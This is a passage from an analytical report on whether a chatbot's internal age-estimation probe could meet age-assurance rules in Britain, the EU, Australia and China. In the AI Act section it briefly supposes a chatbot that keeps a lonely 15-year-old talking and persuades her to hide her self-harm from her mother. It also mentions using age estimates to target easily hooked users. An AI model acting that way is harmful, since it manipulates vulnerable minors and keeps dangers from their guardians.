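Ofcom's *Part 3 guidance on highly effective age assurance* lists methods that can and can't be highly effective, and sets four criteria for the whole process: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. Applying these criteria to a probe shows which of its weaknesses better engineering could fix.

Technical accuracy is how well a method determines age in tests. The probe results described earlier wouldn't persuade a regulator, because the high scores came from artificial conversations and no one has published a probe's error rate for real minors.

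Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* also tells providers that estimate age to use a challenge age, such as the estimated age of 25 that many face scans require. A probe that outputs an age group has no number of years to which an operator could add a buffer. The operator could instead demand strong evidence that a user is an adult. Suppose one user in ten is a minor, and the operator clears only users with at most a 1 percent chance of being one. The odds then have to fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99:

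(1/9) / (1/99) = 11

To pass, a user would have to write something that adults write at least 11 times as often as minors. A question about remortgaging a house might be enough, but a request for a pancake recipe wouldn't be, so the operator would have to send everyone who reveals little about their age to a second check.

Robustness means accuracy in actual use. Ofcom expects providers to test their process in several environments and to counter tricks that children can easily use. A probe does badly on robustness because a 15-year-old can say she is 32. It keeps running after she gains access, unlike a single check, but that helps only if the operator doesn't treat her stated age as final.

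Ofcom's third criterion, reliability, requires that the result be reproducible and that it come from evidence the provider has reason to trust. A probe is reproducible in a narrow sense, because the same model given the same conversation will produce practically the same score. But the same user may get different scores if she asks about cooking one day and chemistry the next. The trust requirement is harder to satisfy because nobody vouches for what a user tells a chatbot about herself, as a bank does for a customer's birth date.

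Wiggin explains that to meet the fairness criterion, a provider should avoid or minimise bias, test on diverse data and monitor accuracy for different groups. A probe's error rates for second-language writers and adults with learning disabilities are still unknown, but an operator could measure them. Ofcom considers facial age estimation capable of being highly effective, so uneven accuracy doesn't necessarily disqualify a method.

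Better data could improve a probe's accuracy and fairness, but they wouldn't stop users from lying or make their words a trusted record.

Ofcom's 2026 report on age assurance considered services that ask users their age and then use a model to infer from their activity whether they are likely to be children. Wiggin's *Age Assurance* reports that Ofcom doesn't consider this combination capable of being highly effective and has urged services to replace or supplement it. Writing to a chatbot is activity on a service, so the same objection would almost certainly apply to a probe and to OpenAI's age prediction. If ChatGPT offered material that required a highly effective check in Britain, OpenAI would have to ask every user who wanted it for stronger proof of age, not only those its prediction had flagged.

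Ofcom decided against setting numerical accuracy thresholds, such as 99 percent, "at this stage", according to SCL's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on age checks to protect children online*. A company with an unusually accurate probe therefore has no published score to aim for. Biometric Update's *Ofcom publishes highly anticipated age assurance statement* noted that the industry remained concerned about measurement.

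### European Union

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms that minors can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. An online platform stores content for its users and spreads it to the public at their request. This definition fits an app with a public library of companion characters much better than it fits a private conversation with a chatbot.

The European Commission published guidelines on Article 28(1) of the Digital Services Act in July 2025. According to the 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025), they apply to platforms that allow minors, that minors mostly use, or whose providers are aware that some users are minors. A platform that bans minors in its terms is still covered if it does nothing effective to keep them out. The awareness test differs from the one in American laws based on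 knowledge. If an operator learned from a probe that some of its users were children, the guidelines might apply to the whole platform, even if the operator couldn't be sure about any particular account.

Small companies are exempt unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors under the DSA* puts the limit at fewer than 50 people and at most €10 million in turnover or assets. Many companies that make companion apps could stay under that limit.

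The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors* matches the type of age check to the risk. It calls for age verification for pornography and gambling, and recommends age estimation in other cases, such as a platform whose terms set a minimum age below 18 because of identified risks. The Commission doesn't consider self-declaration adequate where a service needs an age check. The guidelines include only these three types, so an estimate based on conversation would have to count as age estimation, if it counts at all. It might then suit a companion app that admits users from 16, but not one that offers explicit material.

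Any method of checking age should be accurate, reliable, robust, non-intrusive and non-discriminatory. Whether a probe is non-intrusive is debatable, because it spares users a document check but infers their age from conversations that may be intimate. Under the Digital Services Act, the duty to protect minors doesn't oblige platforms to process additional personal data to find out who is a minor. An operator could argue either that a probe uses only data the operator already has or that the resulting age score is additional data.

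The European Commission's reference standard for age verification is the future EU digital identity wallet. Until the wallet arrives, the standard is the Commission's blueprint for age-verification apps. A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms* (2025) describes the prototype app as the intended "gold standard". The app gives users a proof of age much like the reusable credentials described earlier. A model's internal estimate can't replace such a proof because it has no link to a trusted record.

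#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers many more chatbots, because it regulates AI systems whether or not they belong to a platform. Since February 2025 it has prohibited systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies when the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

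A chatbot that persuades a lonely 15-year-old to keep talking to it and to hide her self-harm from her mother might violate the ban. Because the ban covers effects as well as aims, the operator couldn't defend itself just by showing that it never intended the harm. The ban doesn't require an age check or set an error rate. An operator could use a model's internal age estimate to help it comply, by switching off romantic roleplay for likely minors. But a less scrupulous company could use the same estimate to find the users who are easiest to keep hooked, which is the kind of exploitation the ban is meant to prevent.

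Chatbot providers also have to disclose that their product isn't human. This requirement starts on 2 August 2026, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. It applies to users of every age, so the operator doesn't need to know who is a child.

### Australia

Australia's age-restricted material codes explicitly cover generative AI services and companion chatbots, according to *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* from eSafety, the online safety regulator. The industry wrote the codes, and eSafety registered and enforces them. The six relevant codes took effect on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*. They are separate from the rule that bars under-16s from having social media accounts.

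An operator's duties depend on what its chatbot can produce. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* singles out companion chatbots that can generate material such as sexually explicit content or high-impact violence. An operator could therefore reduce its need for age checks by preventing the chatbot from producing such material for anyone. A lonely child's conversations with a chatbot don't trigger these checks on their own, even if the child becomes dependent on it.

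The Australian codes let providers choose from a range of tools and don't require them to check government ID, according to eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). HSF Kramer's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content* (2025) lists AI-based age estimation as an example, along with photo ID and credit cards. An internal estimate is a form of AI-based estimation, so an Australian operator could at least argue that it qualifies, but a British operator could hardly do so after Ofcom's warning.

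It would still have to show that the method is accurate, robust, fair and reliable. These criteria are nearly the same as Ofcom's four, and a probe has the same problems meeting them in Australia as in the UK. An estimate that took months to flag a child, as some platforms' predictions seemed to under the social media rule, would also defeat the codes' main purpose if the chatbot could generate explicit material in the meantime.

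eSafety says it targets systemic failures rather than individual incidents. An operator is therefore unlikely to face a penalty just because one 17-year-old got past a good system. A probe that missed most teenagers who claimed to be adults would be a systemic failure, even if the operator could explain each miss.

### China

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with four other agencies in April. The rules (available in Japanese translation as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026) cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and educational tools that don't involve such interaction. They would probably cover a general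 chatbot when it acts as someone's girlfriend.

The rules forbid operators from offering minors a virtual partner or relative. Users under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. Operators must also build a minors' mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality. They must let guardians receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block characters and limit spending.

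Operators must require users to state their age when they register. They must also take "effective measures" to identify minors while protecting their privacy. When an operator identifies a minor, it must switch the service to the minors' mode or take other measures the state prescribes, and provide a way to appeal. Because the rules already require users to state their age, the duty to identify minors presumably requires more than accepting the age they give.

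This is the closest legal counterpart to a conversation-based estimate. As in OpenAI's system elsewhere, the operator recognises a likely minor, switches the account and lets the user object. But the text doesn't require operators to analyse conversations, and it doesn't specify when or how they must identify minors. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives age verification as the example of a suitable measure.

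#### From "suspected" to identified minors

The draft was more favourable to age estimates than the final text. It was published in December 2025 with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), and it required operators to be able to recognise minors and to switch any "suspected" minor (疑似未成年人) to the minors' mode. An estimated 60 percent chance that a user is a minor is plausibly enough for suspicion. The final text dropped the word "suspected", so it is less clear that the same estimate amounts to identifying the user as a minor.

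The final text also requires operators to have effective measures for recognising minors, whereas the draft required the ability to recognise them. An operator might have complied with the draft by having a classifier. Now it would need to show that the classifier works, although the rules don't set an acceptable error rate.

Other changes made the rules stricter. The draft would have let guardians consent to emotional companionship for minors, but the final version bans virtual partners for every minor. If the 15-year-old who registered as 22 asked a Chinese chatbot to be her boyfriend, her mother's permission wouldn't make that legal. If her later messages clearly showed that she was harming herself in a way that threatened her life or health, the operator would have to intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact, even though she had asked the chatbot not to tell her mother.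 That duty covers adults too, so it doesn't depend on estimating her age.

#### What an estimate could add

A Chinese industry guideline explicitly mentions automated recognition. CSAC's *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引* (2025) lists four ways to identify minors: real-name checks based on a phone or identity number, the state's identity system for online games, asking users their age, and other "intelligent" analysis. CSAC, a cybersecurity association whose drafting group included Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, encourages companies to improve the "intelligent" analysis within the limits of children's privacy. The guideline isn't law, but it makes it easier to argue that a classifier belongs among the effective measures.

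Latham & Watkins point out that an earlier regulation already requires Chinese operators to verify users' real identities. An age estimate would therefore be most useful when the person typing isn't the account holder, such as a boy using his father's account. Zhang and colleagues built their system for Chinese conversations, so it is an obvious candidate for this use, but its accuracy with real users is unknown.

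An estimate could also help with a duty that doesn't involve individual accounts. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users have to submit a safety assessment, which must cover the age structure of their users. If an operator knows its classifier's error rates, it can estimate the share of minors from the share of users flagged:

share of minors = (share flagged − share of adults flagged) / (share of minors flagged − share of adults flagged)

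At the rates in Zhang and colleagues' test, a service that flagged 14.6 percent of its users would have about 10 percent minors, calculated as (0.146 − 0.062) / (0.904 − 0.062). The operator could calculate this without storing a label on anyone's account. The estimate would be wrong, though, if the error rates for real users differed from those for the synthetic ones.

The same rules make it difficult to train a better classifier. An operator needs the user's separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from conversations, and a guardian's consent to process the data of a child under 14.

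So far, companies have visibly responded by closing services or demanding identification. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued the companion features of their main chatbots on the day the rules took effect. Several other chatbots gained users as a result and began requiring ID before use. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has suffered. But the authorities can also stop a service from registering new users or order it to close, which gives companies a stronger reason to choose a check they can easily defend.

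### A method, a result or a set of protections?

| Rules | Chatbots covered | What makes age matter | Methods | Could an internal estimate be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Online Safety Act | Those with shared content, search or pornography; others if ministers extend the Act | Pornography and certain other harmful material | Those that meet Ofcom's four criteria | No, though it can supplement another check |
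| EU guidelines on minors | Those that form part of an online platform | The risk to minors | Verification for the highest risks, estimation for some others | Possibly, for lower risks |
| EU AI Act, ban on exploitation | AI systems generally | Harm that exploits a user's age | None required | The ban doesn't require an age check |
| Australian codes | Generative AI and companion chatbots | The chatbot's ability to produce restricted material | The provider's choice, if accurate, robust, fair and reliable | Possibly, with much better evidence |
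| Chinese rules | Those offering continuing emotional interaction | Offering such a service to the public | A stated age and "effective measures" | Possibly, alongside the stated age and identity checks |

British regulation mostly concerns the method used to check age. This gives operators some certainty, but an acceptable method can still produce poor results. Ofcom's list includes face scans, yet the dating services that used them without a challenge age could have missed many minors. A probe that missed fewer minors than those scans would still not qualify under Ofcom's current view.

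The AI Act's ban concerns the result, so an operator can comply without knowing anyone's age if its chatbot doesn't exploit children or adults. But the operator may not learn that a conversation violated the ban until a regulator or a court decides it did. The EU guidelines and the Australian codes judge the quality of an age check but leave operators some choice of method.

China's rules specify the protections for children in the most detail but give the least guidance on how to identify children. An internal age estimate is most clearly useful under rules like these, because a child using a parent's verified account still needs the minors' mode. A weak estimate is also risky for the operator, which must defend its measures as effective even though the rules don't set an acceptable error rate.
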